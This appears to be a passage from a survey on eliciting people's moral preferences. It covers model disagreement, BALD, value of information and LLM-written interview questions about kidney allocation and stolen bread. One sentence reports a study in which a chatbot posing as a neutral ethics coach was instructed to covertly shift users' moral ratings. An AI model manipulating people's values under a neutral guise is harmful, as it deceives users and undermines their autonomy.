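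Forcing a choice hides this neutrality. The neutral options also filtered out weak preferences. When Llama 3.1 405B could decline to rank two values, the ranking from its remaining answers predicted its forced choices in dilemmas better, with a correlation of about 0.7 instead of 0.2. Some of its forced answers to the abstract questions evidently carried little information.

Adding a neutral option creates a different problem if the program treats it like any other answer. If six models have to choose and split three against three, their vote entropy is 0.39. If "Depends" is available and all six choose it, the entropy drops to 0, the same score as when all six firmly choose patient A. Free-text answers have the same weakness. If all twelve models in the study by Zhang and colleagues had hedged, they would all have scored near 3 on both values and shown almost no disagreement. A program should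 therefore record the share of neutral answers separately.

How often models choose an undecided option can help identify unsettled cases. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain on questions where three human annotators agreed less. This measure will not work for every subject, since the models in the kidney experiments hardly ever chose the coin flip.

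More answer options can also produce more disagreement. The models in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* chose between five verdicts, including "all at fault" and "no one at fault". This may partly explain why they agreed with one another much less often than the models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, where most cases had two possible answers. Disagreement scores from different formats are not comparable, so a researcher should rank scenarios only against others in the same format.

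Training can remove signs of doubt without improving a model's judgment. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model from Google on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged better. On ambiguous dilemmas from the survey by Scherrer and colleagues, reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% after. On everyday requests for advice, the share of hedged replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

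The model's verdicts became steadier with training, but its judgment did not improve. It picked the right moral for a fable slightly less often (53.4%, down from 56.5%) and accepted a user's slanted account of events slightly more often. The researchers trained only one small model, with one run for each version of the method. Even so, the result shows that a steady verdict is weak evidence that a question is settled. The trained model recognised slightly more of the ambiguous dilemmas as ambiguous (19.1%, up from 16.0%), so asking directly whether a case is ambiguous may provide information that the verdicts no longer do.

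Models trained to be more decisive can still take opposite sides. But if training pushes the whole committee towards the same side, its members will no longer disagree in ways that help find unsettled cases. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from most developers more often keep to the common moral rule, which suggests this may be happening.

### Do models disagree where people do?

The cases that models disagree on do at least look hard. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five frontier models, which agreed on 79. Most of the other 21 involved long-running philosophical disputes or public controversies, such as torturing a prisoner to find a bomb, editing the genes of embryos and using autonomous weapons. However, the study collected no human ratings. The set of disputed cases also changed when the models reasoned at length before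 answering, because they then disagreed on about 5% of the scenarios they had agreed on when answering immediately.

The most direct comparison with people comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 published text-sorting tasks, such as deciding whether a speech is about taxes. Thirteen models and three doctoral students sorted the same 100 texts for each task. The researchers measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. This measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, the models' disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the students were unanimous and 0.250 for those on which they disagreed. If two of the thirteen models dissented on a text, the measure would be about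 0.250. The results for the other seven tasks were almost the same.

Nakamura and colleagues then used the models' disagreement to choose texts for new people to sort, much as a moral survey would. In total, 165 crowd workers sorted the ten texts from each task on which the models had disagreed most and the ten on which they had disagreed least. On the same measure, the workers disagreed 14 percentage points more about the texts that had most divided the models.

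These were questions about what a text says, and some of the disagreement came from unclear instructions. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a kappa-like scale. Clearer wording would not settle whether dependents should count in deciding who gets a kidney. The result is therefore stronger evidence that model disagreement can help find ambiguous wording than that it can help find moral division.

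Russo and colleagues compared models' verdicts on moral dilemmas with people's. They also tested a panel that drew each verdict from a randomly chosen model, and it matched people better than any single model did. Its share of "acceptable" verdicts was still off by 22 percentage points on average, and by about 30 where people split almost evenly. A panel that far off could still correctly rank dilemmas by how much they divide people, for example if it split 80 to 20 on those that divide people evenly and 95 to 5 on the rest. Russo and colleagues measured the gap but not the ranking, so their result doesn't show how well a panel picks out divisive moral questions. By contrast, researchers have measured how well GPT-5's direct forecasts of division correlate with the spread in people's answers.

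A researcher can test a committee's list on a small group before putting it to the public, as long as the test includes cases on which the models agreed. If people are divided on one in twenty of those cases, a random sample of 60 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one on which people are divided.

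## Calculating which question to ask next

Predicting which questions will divide people and looking for disagreement between models both help to find candidate questions for a whole population. But when the aim is to learn how one person weighs the features of a case, the best next question depends on that person's earlier answers. A program can calculate which question to ask next if it has a model of how the person chooses and a rule for comparing the candidates.

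### From answers to weights

The program scores each patient with a utility function, here a weighted sum of the patient's features. Using this function does not necessarily imply utilitarianism, but absolute prohibitions are hard to include because a large enough advantage on one feature can outweigh anything else. Keswani and colleagues leave such explicit moral constraints to future work.

Only the differences between the two patients affect the choice. In the kidney comparison, patient A has three more dependents than patient B and four more years of waiting, but would work 20 fewer hours a week. Suppose the program currently estimates the person's weights at 0.5 per dependent, 0.2 per year of waiting and 0.1 per weekly work hour. A's lead is then 1.5 + 0.8 − 2.0 = 0.3, so the program narrowly predicts that the person will choose A. Because people do not always answer the same way, many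 models turn the lead into a probability. If the random variation in the person's answers has a standard deviation of 1 on this scale, a lead of 0.3 means a 62% chance of choosing A.

In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, the program refitted the weights after each answer, drew 1,000 random pairs, rated how informative each would be and asked about the highest-rated one. Both of the rating methods they tried did better than random questions when the simulated people answered consistently and used a weighted sum, but noisy answers and changing preferences can remove this advantage.

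### Entropy and expected information gain

A single best estimate of the weights does not show how far off it might be. A Bayesian program instead keeps a probability for every hypothesis about the person and updates all of them after each answer. It can then measure how uncertain it is by the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one possibility is certain. With two possibilities, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they are equally likely, and it is 0.29 bits when the odds are 95 to 5.

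The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer will reduce the entropy of the hypotheses. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed choosing experiments this way in 1956. Calculated directly, it requires the program to work out its new beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate question. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used an equivalent formula that needs only the probabilities of the answers. In the notation of Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, it reads:

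EIG(x) = H[p(y; x)] − E[H[p(y | θ; x)]]

Here x is the question, y is the answer and θ is the rule the person follows. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the rule were known, averaged over the hypotheses. This remainder comes from the person's inconsistency, so it provides no information about the rule. Subtracting it leaves only the uncertainty due to not knowing the rule.

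Suppose a person decides which of two patients gets a kidney by only one feature, which is equally likely to be dependents, waiting time or work hours. If the patients differ on that feature, the person follows the rule 95% of the time. If they don't, the choice is 50–50. The program can ask one of three questions, and "yes" means giving the kidney to the first patient.

- Question 1 compares two patients who match on all three features.
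- Question 2 compares a patient who has more dependents with one who has waited longer. Their work hours are equal.
- Question 3 compares patients A and B. A has more dependents and has waited longer, while B would work more.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "yes" if dependents decide | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance of "yes" if waiting time decides | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
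| Chance of "yes" if work hours decide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Overall chance of "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Average uncertainty if the rule were known (bits) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Expected information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

For Question 2, the average uncertainty once the rule is known is (0.286 + 0.286 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.524, which leaves a gain of about 0.48 bits. A "yes" raises the probability of the dependents rule from 33% to 63% and cuts that of the waiting-time rule to 3%. The answer to Question 1 is just as uncertain, but it would give no information about which rule is right, because every hypothesis gives the same 50–50 forecast. Question 3 brings the largest gain even though its answer is the most predictable of the three, so the most uncertain question is often not the most informative.

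Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the same point with a guessing game in which a program has to identify a famous person. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is very uncertain (0.89 bits), but it would be almost as uncertain if the person's identity were known (0.88 bits), so asking gains only 0.01 bits of information about who the person is. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits. A badly worded dilemma is like the metal question because people may waver over it whatever their principles.

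The gains change with every answer. If the person says "yes" to Question 3, the dependents and waiting-time rules each rise to 49%, and the work-hours rule falls to 3%. Another question like Question 3 would now gain only 0.09 bits, while the gain from Question 2 rises from 0.48 to 0.70 bits, so the program should ask Question 2 next.

### The pair nearest the boundary

Tong and Koller proposed a simpler rule in 2001, which needs only one best estimate of the weights. It picks the candidate pair closest to the decision boundary, where the two patients' estimated scores are equal. If people never made mistakes, each answer would rule out every set of weights that predicts the opposite choice, and the answer to a nearly tied pair should rule out about half of the remaining sets. The rule also takes little computation, because the program fits the weights once and then only calculates the difference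 between the two patients' scores for each candidate pair.

However, two patients can be nearly tied for different reasons. The program's estimates of the weights may be too uncertain to predict which patient the person would choose, in which case the question is a good one. Or the estimates may be precise and the two patients evenly balanced. Two nearly identical patients will also be close to a tie under any weights, so comparing them reveals very little. Houlsby and colleagues describe the same problem with a rule that picks the question whose answer is most uncertain, which can repeatedly select cases where the answers are noisy. That rule did badly on an artificial dataset in which they had placed a block of noisy cases on the boundary.

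### Bayesian active learning by disagreement

Houlsby and colleagues' rule picks the question with the highest expected information gain. They named it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it favours questions on which the hypotheses are individually confident but contradict one another. It is a form of query by committee in which the members are possible sets of weights for one person, not language models from different companies. BALD also accounts for each member's confidence, whereas a simple vote would treat a 51% chance that the person chooses patient A the same as a 99% chance.

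With more than a few features, a program cannot list every possible set of weights. Houlsby and colleagues therefore used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates one patient's lead over the other and gives a standard deviation for that estimate. They derived a formula that uses these two numbers to closely approximate the information gain.

The formula shows how much the two rules can differ. On the scale used above, the random variation in a person's answers has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the estimated lead is 0, give or take 0.2, in one pair and 1, give or take 2, in another. The boundary rule picks the first pair, though asking about it would gain only about 0.02 bits. BALD picks the second, which would gain about 0.49 bits. If the program were equally unsure of the lead in every candidate pair, both rules would choose the pair nearest a tie.

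In tests on artificial data, eight standard datasets and three sets of preferences, BALD was the best method or close to it each time. On average, every rival needed more answers than BALD to reach the same accuracy on the classification tasks, although the closest needed a median of only 1.4 more. BALD sometimes chose poorly at the start, when it had little data, so Houlsby and colleagues suggest picking the first few questions at random. None of these datasets contained moral judgments, so the results support the method's general efficiency but not its accuracy on moral questions.

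### Matching people to a definition of fairness

An early use of active learning on moral questions concerned fairness. Computer scientists have proposed several mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm, and an algorithm generally cannot satisfy all of them at once. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to find out which of four definitions best matched each person's judgments. Demographic parity requires an algorithm to give positive predictions to the same share of each group. Error parity requires equal error rates across groups, and the other two each concern one type of error.

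Each test showed two algorithms' predictions about ten people, along with the true outcomes, and the participant chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory. There were 9,262 possible tests, and each participant took at most 20. In simulations, random selection needed at least 600 tests to identify a person's definition with confidence, while adaptive selection needed about 20.

The selection rule came from *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010), which found that choosing questions one at a time by information gain has a weakness, because some questions are useful only in combination. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a husband and wife would choose the same patient, A or B, and each spouse is equally likely to choose either. One spouse's answer gives no information about whether they agree, so its expected gain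 is 0, but the two answers together show whether they do. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise notes that a question can be worth asking because its answer makes later questions useful.

Golovin and colleagues' rule, EC², gives a question credit for each pair of conflicting possibilities it separates, so it would count the first spouse's answer as progress. Srivastava and colleagues used a faster approximation, which picks the question expected to most increase the sum of the hypotheses' squared probabilities. This sum grows as probability concentrates on one hypothesis. The approximation would still give the first spouse's answer no credit. It scores the three kidney questions 0, 0.18 and 0.26, ranking them in the same order as information gain does.

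Of 100 participants who judged predictions about crime, the program matched 80 to demographic parity with a probability above 80%. It did the same for 73 of another 100 who judged predictions about skin cancer. It could not confidently match 14 participants in the first group and 24 in the second to any definition. Demographic parity may be popular partly because it is simple, since it is the only one of the four definitions that a participant can check without looking at the true outcomes.

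Srivastava and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment with a screen that showed the relevant figures for every definition. Demographic parity still matched 17 of 20 people on crime but only 9 of 20 on cancer, so the cancer result is less secure. The method also cannot detect a view of fairness that the researchers left out. Participants with a fifth view would either go unmatched or be matched to the nearest of the four.

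*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that research matching fairness definitions to public opinion assumes people are good judges of what is fair. Learning a person's view with fewer questions does not support that assumption.

### Choosing questions for the worst case

A hospital may care less about a person's exact weights than about which policy to adopt. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that chooses questions to improve the final policy recommendation. The program keeps the set of all weights compatible with the answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency, and does not assign probabilities to them. It rates each policy by its guaranteed score, which is the lowest score that any of these weights would give it. For each candidate question, it assumes the least helpful answer and finds the policy with the highest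 guaranteed score. It then picks the question for which that score is highest.

Suppose a hospital can adopt policy P or policy Q. P scores 0.8 on helping patients with dependents and 0.4 on rewarding long waits, while Q scores 0.2 and 0.6. If the person puts weight w on the first aim and 1 − w on the second, P is worth 0.4 + 0.4w and Q is worth 0.6 − 0.4w. Before any questions are asked, P guarantees 0.4 and Q guarantees 0.2.

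The program could ask the person to choose between P and Q. The answer would show whether w is above or below 0.25, and the chosen policy would then guarantee at least 0.5. Or the program could ask which aim matters more, which would show whether w is above or below 0.5. If the person says waiting matters more, each policy guarantees only 0.4, so this question might not improve the guarantee. Under the robust rule, the program therefore asks about P and Q. But if all values of w are equally likely and the person answers reliably, asking which aim matters more has the higher information gain, 1 bit compared with 0.81.

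Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic. If the hospital could also adopt a policy halfway between P and Q, that policy would score 0.5 on both aims, guaranteeing 0.5 without any questions. Vayanos and colleagues prove more generally that no question can improve the worst-case score when any blend of the available policies is possible. Yet a person who cares only about dependents would value P at 0.8, so asking could still help them a great deal. The proof does not apply to another version they offer, which minimises the worst possible regret, meaning the gap between the recommended policy and the one that would have been best.

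In simulations with 50 artificial people, the robust rule achieved a much higher guaranteed score than its rivals. After ten questions, its guarantee averaged 0.94, compared with 0.70 for random questions, on a scale where 0 is the score with no questions asked and 1 is the score with full knowledge of the weights. But the rule is designed to maximise this score, so a more neutral measure is how highly the recommended item ranked under the person's true weights.

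| Average true rank of the recommendation (1 is best) | After 5 questions | After 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Robust rule | 5.65 | 4.32 |
| Best-known Bayesian rival in the test (the ellipsoidal method) | 7.53 | 4.00 |
| Random questions | 10.26 | 7.05 |

On this measure, the robust rule did clearly better after five questions, but the ellipsoidal method did slightly better after ten. The robust rule is therefore most attractive when people will answer only a few questions.

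Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested the rule on real people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They simulated 25 policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, using British data from April to July 2020. Participants compared the policies by outcomes such as the number of life-years saved and the chance of survival in each age group. Everyone answered ten questions chosen by the robust rule and ten random ones. Half of the participants started with each set, and three short puzzles between the sets helped to clear participants' memory. The program recommended one policy based on each set of answers, and the participant chose between the two.

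Of the 193 participants, 155 preferred one recommendation to the other, with 94 choosing the robust recommendation and 61 the alternative. The 21% advantage that Johnston and colleagues report is the difference between those two shares, 61% and 39%. With a sample of this size, the true share who would prefer the robust recommendation could plausibly be from 53% to 68%.

The program used the same worst-case rule to make both recommendations, so the difference came from the questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that choosing questions well improves recommendations for real people. But Johnston and colleagues compared the robust rule only with random questions, so the result does not show whether BALD would have done better. They also did not check whether either recommendation was the participant's favourite among the 25 policies. About half of the participants said they worked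 in healthcare, and the rest may have found the policies hard to judge.

The experiment also showed that a heavy calculation need not keep people waiting. Participants could prefer either policy or say they were indifferent, which gives 29,523 possible sequences of one to nine answers. Johnston and colleagues calculated the best next question for each sequence in advance and stored the results in a table.

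### Questions that would change a decision

Like the robust rule, the value of information rates a question by the decision that follows, but it uses probabilities instead of the worst case. It is the expected result of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of the best decision now. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a penalty for asking, picks the question with the highest net value and stops when none has a positive net value. A question matters only if some answer to it would change what the hospital does, now or after later questions. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly states that an answer has no positive information value if it changes neither the program's beliefs nor the value of its later actions.

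This can reverse the ranking that information gain produces. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the person who decides by dependents, waiting time or work hours, the hospital's software can rank patients only by dependents or by waiting time. If the person follows one of these two rules and the hospital picks the other, ten kidneys a year will go to patients the person would not have chosen. If the person decides by work hours, both settings do equally badly. Before asking anything, the hospital has a one-in-three chance of picking the wrong setting when the other would have matched the person's rule, so this avoidable mistake misdirects an average of 3.3 kidneys a year.

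Question 3, about patients A and B, has the highest information gain. But whatever the person answers, the dependents and waiting-time rules remain equally likely, so the answer does not help the hospital choose a setting, and the question's value is 0. Question 2 sets dependents against waiting time. Either answer cuts the chance of the avoidable mistake from 33% to 3%, which prevents an average of three wrong allocations a year.

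The stakes can matter as much as the uncertainty. Suppose the hospital must also decide whether to admit patients over 80 to the waiting list, which affects 100 people a year. It is already 90% sure that the person would admit them. A fully reliable answer would provide 0.47 bits of information, slightly less than Question 2. But it has a 10% chance of preventing 100 wrong decisions a year, so its expected value is 10 wrong decisions prevented a year.

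| | Expected information gain (bits) | Wrong decisions prevented per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1: matched patients | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2: dependents against waiting time | 0.48 | 3 |
| Question 3: patients A and B | 0.65 | 0 |
| Admitting patients over 80 | 0.47 | 10 |

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) expresses the general principle as expected regret, the loss a person risks by acting now instead of with full information. Uncertainty matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences, and hardly at all when every available action would turn out about equally well.

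Value of information has practical drawbacks. Golovin and colleagues show that calculating it one question at a time can undervalue questions that are useful only in combination. The calculation can also be slow. With 1,000 candidate questions and two possible answers to each, a program may have to update its model 2,000 times before every question, whereas BALD needs only one update. Houlsby and colleagues also point out that a researcher may not know in advance which decisions the model will be used for. In that case, information gain makes more sense because it does not depend on any particular decision.

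Moral questions are also harder to rank because somebody has to put a number on how bad each mistake would be. The table above treats turning away an 80-year-old as being as bad as giving a kidney to the wrong patient. If the hospital considered it only a quarter as bad, the value of the question about patients over 80 would fall from 10 to 2.5, and Question 2 would rank first. The person answering the questions may disagree with the hospital about these stakes. A hospital should therefore recalculate the ranking under several plausible sets of stakes, and if the top question changes, it can ask the person about the stakes first.

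## Letting a language model write the questions

The methods in the previous section all pick from a prepared list of questions. If those questions describe patients only by dependents, waiting time and work hours, the answers can never show that a participant would put former kidney donors first. A language model that writes its questions during the conversation can follow up on such a view as soon as the participant mentions it. But the researcher gives up some control, because nobody checks the wording before the participant reads it, two participants may never answer the same question, and the program no longer has a complete list of the views a person might hold.

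### Three kinds of question about a stolen loaf

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran the founding experiment. In their method, generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model questions a person, and a model then uses the transcript to predict that person's judgments on new cases. GPT-4 did both jobs. Each participant who talked to it got one of three kinds of question:

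- invented cases to judge, such as stealing bread for your family from a large company that would not notice the loss
- yes-or-no questions, such as whether you may steal a loaf if you can afford it but the shop is closed
- open questions, such as how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread.

The study divided its 388 participants among three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, what a valid email address looks like, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. Each had up to five minutes. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they would say yes to each. A method scored well if it quickly raised the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answers.

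The moral part had 121 participants, about 30 for each method. All three kinds of question significantly improved GPT-4's predictions over having no information about the person. Yes-or-no questions also did better than the paragraphs people wrote themselves, but no method's advantage over the paragraphs was significant in this part. Significant advantages over the older methods appeared only in the parts about articles and email addresses. The experiment shows that five minutes of questions help a model predict a person's moral views, but not that they help more than what the person could write unaided.

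Answering questions was generally no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier, especially when participants only had to judge cases or say yes or no. The paragraphs also covered less than participants thought. In the moral part, their average rating of how well their answers covered their views fell from 5.4 to 4.8 out of 7 after they saw the test cases. Participants reported that the chatbot raised more new considerations about bread and email addresses than about articles.

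New considerations can also change people's minds. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared how often questioned participants and paragraph writers said yes to each test case, and they found no shift. This is weak evidence that the questions had no influence. With about 90 people in one group and 30 in the other, the margin of error on any single moral case is about 20 percentage points, and the comparison would miss people who moved in opposite directions. Questions can be used to push people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a supposedly neutral ethics coach had instructions to shift people's ratings through questions and comparisons.

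Li and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with GPT-4 playing invented characters, such as a follower of Kant's ethics. The methods that worked best on the characters were generally those that worked best on people when the questions were about articles or email addresses, but not when they were about moral judgments. A method that works on simulated people therefore still needs to be tested on real people before anyone relies on it for moral questions.

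### How BED-LLM chooses what to ask

The GATE prompt simply told GPT-4 to write the most informative question it could. Choudhury and colleagues added a calculation. Their method, BED-LLM, published in 2025 and revised in 2026, repeats six steps:

1. **Sample hypotheses.** The language model lists possible answers to what the program wants to find out, with instructions to make them varied.
2. **Discard contradictions.** The model estimates how likely each hypothesis makes the answers already given. If any of those probabilities falls below a threshold (0.2 in the experiments), the hypothesis goes. The rest count as equally likely.
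3. **Propose questions.** The model writes several multiple-choice questions.
4. **Estimate information gain.** For each question, the model gives the probability of each answer under each hypothesis, and the program applies the formula from the previous section.
5. **Ask** the question with the highest expected gain.
6. **Update.** The program records the answer, keeps the hypotheses that still fit and asks the model for new ones.

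Suppose the topic is stealing bread, and a participant has said that a parent may take a loaf from a supermarket for a starving child. The model lists five principles the participant might hold. Under "Stealing is never acceptable", that answer has a probability of only 0.05, so the program discards the principle. Four principles remain: theft is acceptable only to save a life, acceptable for anyone who cannot afford food, acceptable whenever the owner will not notice, or acceptable only on someone else's behalf. The table shows the chance of a "yes" to three possible next questions under each principle.

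| Question | To save a life | Cannot afford food | Owner won't notice | For someone else | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a penniless man who has missed one meal take a supermarket loaf for himself? | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| May a starving man take a supermarket loaf for himself? | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Does an unfair society make theft more acceptable? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

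The program asks about the man who has missed one meal. If the participant says no, that rules out the second and third principles. The question about the starving man would then provide 0.71 bits of information, so it is a good one to ask next. The model also adds new principles that fit both answers, such as "only parents may steal, and only for their own children", which a fixed list of features might never have included.

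Step 2 can reject a participant's real principle because of one unusual answer. If a participant gives their usual answer 86.4% of the time, as the average participant did on the contested kidney pair, the chance of at least one unusual answer in five questions is about 52%. Unless the model's prediction allowed for some wavering on the question that got the unusual answer, the program will discard the real principle and reject it again whenever the model proposes it.

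### Why the program does not simply ask the model what it believes

A method that would take much less computation is to show the model the conversation so far and ask it to guess what the person believes. Choudhury and colleagues found problems with this. When they sampled 200 separate guesses about the identity of a famous person, most were one of a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Models also made guesses that contradicted earlier answers. After being told that the person was male, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. One likely reason is that models are best at linking a prompt to things in their training data, but a user's particular preferences can be predicted only from that user's own answers.

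Playing 20 Questions with 100 animals as targets, GPT-4o identified 93% of them using the full BED-LLM method. Without the filtering in step 2, it identified 25%, fewer than the 45% it identified by asking its own questions without the method. When GPT-4o was given the filtered hypotheses and the candidate questions but chose the best question itself, without the calculation, it identified 70%. Both the filter and the calculation therefore contribute a lot. Across all tests of the game, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with letting the model ask its own questions.

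The second test was about taste in films. A model played each of 200 users, following a profile based on real film ratings, and answered five multiple-choice questions. BED-LLM's recommendations then received higher ratings than recommendations from unaided questioning, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different models. The improvement was less dramatic than in the guessing game, because unaided questioning already worked fairly well.

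Neither test is about morality, and models gave the answers in both. An animal's properties are also fixed before the questions start, whereas a person may have no view about the man who missed one meal until the program asks. The results are good evidence that the calculation helps a model ask better questions, but nobody has shown that it does so when the questions are about people's moral views.

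Newer models may need less help updating their beliefs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (October 2026) found that models still generally broke the rules of probability when they revised their beliefs without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models, however, calculated the correct probabilities in an invented world of protein types and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. Filbry and colleagues suggest that procedures such as BED-LLM's filter may become unnecessary.

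Moral interviews would then take fewer resources to run, but the probabilities could still be wrong. In the protein world, the researchers set how likely each result was for each type of protein. No such figure exists for the probability that someone who accepts theft only to save a life would excuse a man who stole after missing one meal, so the model has to guess it. Knowing what to ask is also a separate skill. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports that models could often tell that a logic problem lacked information but not identify what was missing.

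### An hour of questions that predicted nothing

The closest trial of adaptive interviewing about values gave a discouraging result. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a DeepSeek model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. Each interview had ten questions that covered different parts of the person's psychology and invited stories from their life, then three to five follow-ups based on their answers. The participants then responded to 25 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers tested how well GPT-5 could predict their responses.

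| What the prediction was based on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 with the main answers and adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 with the interviewer's summary | 38.8% |

Predictions based on an hour of conversation were no more accurate than predictions made knowing nothing about the person. For 26 of the participants, Su and colleagues also compared the adaptive follow-ups with four fixed ones that everybody answered. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, too close to tell apart. The sample was small, but large enough to make it unlikely that the interviews improved accuracy by much more than three or four points.

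To find out why, they had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions on multiple-choice dilemmas, it found nothing in the interview that separated the person's choice from the other options. In a second check, without seeing the answers, it found relevant material for 52% of the 782 combinations of person and dilemma, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation in only 9. Someone may talk about loyalty and honesty, for example, without revealing whether they would report a friend who cheats. The option that the material supported was the person's choice 35% of the time, while guessing the most common answer was right 48% of the time on the same cases.

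The interviews did contain information about personality. With the follow-ups, GPT-5 identified people's self-reported Myers-Briggs type 54% of the time, up from 33%. But a description of someone's character isn't enough to predict how they will trade one value off against another.

This is consistent with the experiment on stolen bread, because the questions and test cases there were about the same narrow topic, while the one-hour interview covered the person's whole life and the interviewer was not preparing for any particular decision. Su and colleagues recommend short scenarios that closely resemble the decisions to be predicted. Their fixed follow-up questions, about things like a forced compromise or a broken rule, were apparently still too general. A hospital that wants to know how people would allocate kidneys should therefore have the model ask about kidneys. *AI-Moderated Interviews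 for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) likewise found no evidence that adaptive interviews predicted consumers' ratings better than fixed ones.

People may also be too easily impressed by what a chatbot has learned about them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion for a month, and a model then filled in a values questionnaire on their behalf. Its answers matched their own only moderately. It overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yet 13 of the 20 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values. A participant's approval is therefore a poor check on a model's summary, and it is better to test whether the summary predicts their answers to new cases.

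### Principles that the model never thinks of

Suppose a participant objects to taking the supermarket loaf because the shop assistant will have to pay for it. None of the four principles in the table mentions the assistant, so each predicts the same answer whether or not the assistant pays. A question about this therefore has an expected gain of zero, and the program will never choose it. The program may then assign a high probability to the wrong principle.

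Chari and Pattanaik (2026) studied this problem in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, using hidden rules about the numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed possible rules, and the program asked whether particular numbers fitted. None of the three ways of choosing questions found "one less than a prime" or "twice a square minus 2" within 50 questions, because Gemini almost never proposed the right rule.

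On all four of the simplest rules, choosing questions by information gain took longer than choosing them at random. When the rule was "multiples of 4", the program asked about 64 and 32, got two yeses and became certain that the rule was "powers of 2". It recovered only when it asked about 36, and needed seven questions in all, compared with two for random selection. Chari and Pattanaik explain that an informative answer can eliminate most of the hypotheses at once, and the model then often proposes invalid or overly narrow replacements. On each of the eight harder rules, information gain did at least as well as random selection. The test was small and used one model, but it supports including some questions that are not chosen by information gain.

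Open questions are an obvious way to discover a missing principle, since the participant can mention the shop assistant unprompted. The program can then add that principle to its list and resume the calculation. A "none of the above" option, which Choudhury and colleagues included in the film test, at least shows that something is missing.

### Questions with an answer already built in

Open questions can contain assumptions too. In the bread experiment, GPT-4 asked about the role of social systems in making people feel compelled to steal. A participant who sees theft as a matter of personal responsibility has to reject the premise before answering. Others may accept it, and the transcript will then make social causes look more important to them than they are.

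*When Models Choose the Question* (Hong and Yoon, 2026) examined what models ask when nobody gives them a question. In 576 AI-only discussions, models read a chapter of a philosophical novel for children, and each proposed a question. They then discussed the questions and voted for one. The first questions took various forms, but after discussion the share offering two explicit alternatives had risen by 45.4 percentage points, and such questions made up 69.1% of those selected. For example, "When is it wrong to steal?" might become "Is stealing wrong because it breaks a rule or because it hurts someone?" A person who thinks the wrongness depends on the thief's character would agree with neither answer.

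The set-up probably encouraged this. Most participants were told to lean towards one of two opposite extremes, such as too much or too little of some quality, which invites questions about which side is right. Participants who leaned towards excess wrote 54% of the selected questions, compared with about 36% if everyone had had an equal chance. The participant with no assigned leaning wrote only 17%. A group of models with strong opposing views may therefore be a poor source of neutral questions.

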